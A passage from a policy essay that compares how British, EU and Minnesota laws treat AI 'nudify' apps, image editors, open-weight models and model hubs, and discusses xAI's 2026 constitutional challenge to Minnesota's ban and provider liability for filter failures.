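The law may also leave a gap for pictures made without a source photo. If someone types a famous woman's name into a generator, there is no obvious original to compare with the result. The state could argue that any clothed photo of her counts as the original, but the law's wording leaves this unclear.

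### Four products under the three laws

The next table applies each law to four products: an undressing app that accepts any photo, a general image editor that refuses requests for nudes, an open-weight image model, and a model hub that hosts a LoRA of the engineer. The entries are interpretations of the laws' text, not court rulings, and cover only pictures of adults.

| Product | UK | EU | Minnesota |
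|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing app | A crime | Banned | Banned, even if the person shown consents |
| General editor with refusals | Probably lawful | Lawful if the safeguards are adequate | A violation whenever a user gets a nude past the refusals |
| Open-weight model | Depends on how the developer trained, described and released it | Depends on its safeguards and how much work it takes to get nudes from it | Depends on whether using it takes "technical skill" |
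| Hub with a LoRA of the engineer | Protected until it knows the file is a generator, then must remove it promptly | Unclear | Unclear, and federal law may protect the hub |

All three laws ban undressing apps, because the purpose of those apps is obvious. The laws differ most on general-purpose image editors. A company whose editor reliably refuses to make intimate images of real people is safe under the EU law and probably under the British one, but the text of Minnesota's law does not take such refusals into account.

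The bans are harder to apply to open-weight models. In the EU, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Users could turn off the first Stable Diffusion's safety filter in the code, which hardly seems significant. Retraining a model on thousands of sexual pictures probably is. A LoRA that someone else has trained falls in between, because making it took skill but adding it to the model may take only a few clicks. If regulators decide that adding a downloaded LoRA is not a significant modification, developers will have to consider what other people can easily add to their models. That would be a good reason to run the retraining tests that Kamachee and colleagues found missing.

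The EU ban also refers to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. A developer who publishes only the weights could therefore argue that it has not put a system on the market. But the recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss what providers should do about misuse, so lawmakers didn't mean to exempt everything people can download.

Minnesota's skill exemption probably doesn't cover an open model that takes an afternoon to install if the user then only has to upload a photo and press a button. The definition concerns skill in shaping the picture, not in installing the program.

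The engineer's LoRA may contain nothing sexual, and someone could use it to make a birthday card, so in Britain the uploader's description and sample pictures would be important evidence. The hub is safe while it doesn't know that the file is a generator, so it has little reason to check, but a complaint from the engineer could change that. In the EU, the LoRA may not count as an AI system by itself. In Minnesota, the hub could argue that nobody nudifies anything on its website, and that Section 230 protects it because a user uploaded the file. The state law expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged.

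### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company wanted the court to suspend the law while the case continued. The US Justice Department filed in support of its challenge, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes his findings that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the September ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question.

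xAI appealed, and on 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026, carries the Reuters account). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. It therefore reveals little about how the judges see the First Amendment. Its reach may also be narrower than the headlines suggest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of 31 July describes xAI's request as one to bar enforcement against xAI. If the appeals court granted only that, the state can still pursue ordinary undressing apps.

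#### Lawful pictures

xAI accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. Its complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), argues that the law also punishes AI companies for helping users to create a large amount of protected speech. It includes satirical pictures of President Trump and Elon Musk in scant clothing. According to Fortune (2026), the company also objects that the law covers pictures that people consented to or made of themselves, that its definition of an "intimate part" includes body parts people routinely show in public, and that it has no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

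In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody would take a parody for a real picture. This is true of a crude cartoon but not of all satire, since a realistic fake can also make a political point. The office also writes that a satirist could lawfully make a picture of a shirtless politician in Photoshop but not with an automatic tool, advice that would be unnecessary if the law already exempted satire.

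The office's answer on consent is also weak. It argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one, but a performer may want to sell AI-made pictures of herself without posing for each one, and other people may want to see how their bodies might look after surgery. Few people may want such pictures, but a consent exception would protect those who do, with little downside.

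The state has a better reply on the definition of an intimate part. A swimmer who chooses to compete in tight trunks has not suffered the same injury as a clothed man whose photo a stranger alters to show him in them. On this reading, Minnesota's law covers many of the bikini pictures that the EU ban leaves out, which seems right given how Maddie and other women reacted to such pictures.

#### A tool or speech

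Minnesota argues more broadly that the law regulates a tool rather than speech. It compares selling the software to selling a lock pick for breaking into bookshops, which has nothing to do with the freedom to read. If the courts agree, they will apply a fairly lenient test, under which the law may not burden *substantially* more speech than necessary. If they decide that the law targets the content of pictures, the state must show that it chose the least restrictive means.

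xAI seems to have the better of this point, because the only way to tell whether a program has broken the law is to look at what its picture shows. The state has a stronger argument about the scale of the challenge. xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law, and so has to show that it forbids a substantial amount of lawful speech compared with what it rightly forbids. The company gave examples of lawful pictures but no count. Its complaint did reveal that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material.

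Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, despises undressing apps but thinks Minnesota's new law is clearly unconstitutional. The state's supreme court upheld an older law against sharing intimate pictures in 2020, under the strictest constitutional test. But that law applied only to people who intentionally shared a picture without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, medicine and education. The new law has none of these limits. Masnick adds that the state can't defend it as a law against child abuse images, because it isn't limited to pictures of minors.

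Masnick's comparison is persuasive, and the British and European laws strengthen it because their provisions on consent and safeguards show that a less restrictive ban is possible. But Minnesota's lawmakers could fix their law's faults in a few sentences. If a court struck the law down, that would not mean that the First Amendment forbids every duty on the makers of image generators.

### Preventing the first picture

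The best argument for regulating providers is that the other measures depend on someone discovering the picture. At a hearing in the Minnesota legislature, Jessica Guistolise testified that a friend of more than 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made several pornographic images and videos of her, and of more than 80 other women. None of them could have hashed or reported a picture they didn't know existed. A generator that blocked such requests would have protected all of them, including any who never found out.

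The Minnesota Attorney General's Office compares rules about distribution to catching a leak in buckets instead of stopping it at the source. It adds that prosecution works only if the police can identify the man who made the picture.

xAI argues that making a picture is less harmful than sharing it, so Minnesota should rely on its existing law against sharing deepfakes and on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state replies that the violation happens as soon as the software produces the picture. People can reasonably disagree about how badly a private fake wrongs a woman who never hears of it. But she may hear of it later, when its maker sends it to a friend or loses his phone, and by then no law can make the friend forget it. That risk is enough to justify stopping the picture at the start, even for someone who thinks the private act itself is a minor wrong.

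Providers can also act quickly in response to a law. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says xAI admits it can disable the feature selectively.

#### What a provider can't know

A host can learn that the person in a picture objects, but the provider of an image tool usually can't. The host knows the engineer didn't consent once she sends a removal request. If a stranger uploads her portrait to an image editor, the provider sees only the photo and the stranger's instruction.

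The provider therefore has to check consent or refuse every realistic nude of a real person. A general-purpose image editor can sensibly refuse them all, because very few of its customers have a lawful need for them. A service for adult performers could check identity documents and ask for a live picture. Either approach is easier to apply than the rules for hosts, who have to distinguish abusive nudes from millions of lawful ones.

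#### How strict the duty should be

Refusals sometimes fail, and the laws differ in who pays when they do. Suppose people in Minnesota make *N* edits a year with one company's tool, a share *a* of them are attempts to undress someone, and the filter misses a share *m* of those attempts. If each success counts as one unlawful use, the largest possible penalty is

*N* × *a* × *m* × $500,000.

The table uses invented figures of 10 million edits and one attempt in a thousand.

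| Share of attempts the filter misses | Fake nudes made | Largest penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,000 | $500 million |
| 1% | 100 | $50 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | $5 million |

Under Minnesota's rule, the company always gains by improving its filter. But it could also avoid the risk entirely by refusing to edit any photo of a person in the state, which would block 9,990,000 harmless edits to prevent 10,000 attempts. Under the EU's rule, a company that misses 1% is not at risk if nobody else can do better. It can keep offering the harmless edits, but has less reason to reduce the 1% until a competitor does.

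The EU's approach is better for general tools, provided that regulators measure how often safeguards fail and raise the standard as the technology improves. It depends on outside testing, because a provider can easily describe a weak filter as state of the art. Strict liability is better for undressing apps, since the public loses little if they close.

#### Suppliers abroad

All three governments will struggle to punish an anonymous operator in another country. The British Act expressly covers British citizens and companies that act abroad, so it would still apply to a Briton running an app from Thailand. To prosecute a foreign operator, the authorities would have to find him and argue that supplying a customer in England counts as committing the offence there.

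The rule on storage may help more. An online service that stores a generator for someone else is protected only until it knows what the file is, and must then promptly remove it or block access. British police could write to a hosting company about an undressing site so that the company could no longer claim ignorance. Amazon and Cloudflare serve most of the sites Indicator reviewed, so a few letters could affect much of the trade. The letters would work only if the hosting company was doing something the offence covers, and a site could move to a less cooperative host.

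This applies the same notice-and-removal approach to tools instead of pictures. It should work better here because there are far fewer undressing sites than pictures.

#### Files already downloaded

None of these laws can remove a model that is already on someone's computer. The British offence doesn't cover possession of an adult image generator, and Minnesota's law is aimed at whoever controls the service. The EU expects providers to correct misuse of their systems, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they released those systems. For a downloadable model, that may mean only publishing a safer version, which people may not switch to.

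Lawmakers could make it a crime to possess such a generator, as Britain has done for generators of child abuse images. But millions of people have general image models on their computers for lawful reasons, and most of those models can produce a nude with some effort. A possession offence would therefore have to be limited to tools adapted for this abuse, such as a LoRA trained to make nude images of one particular woman. It would then mainly help police who had already seized someone's computer for another reason.
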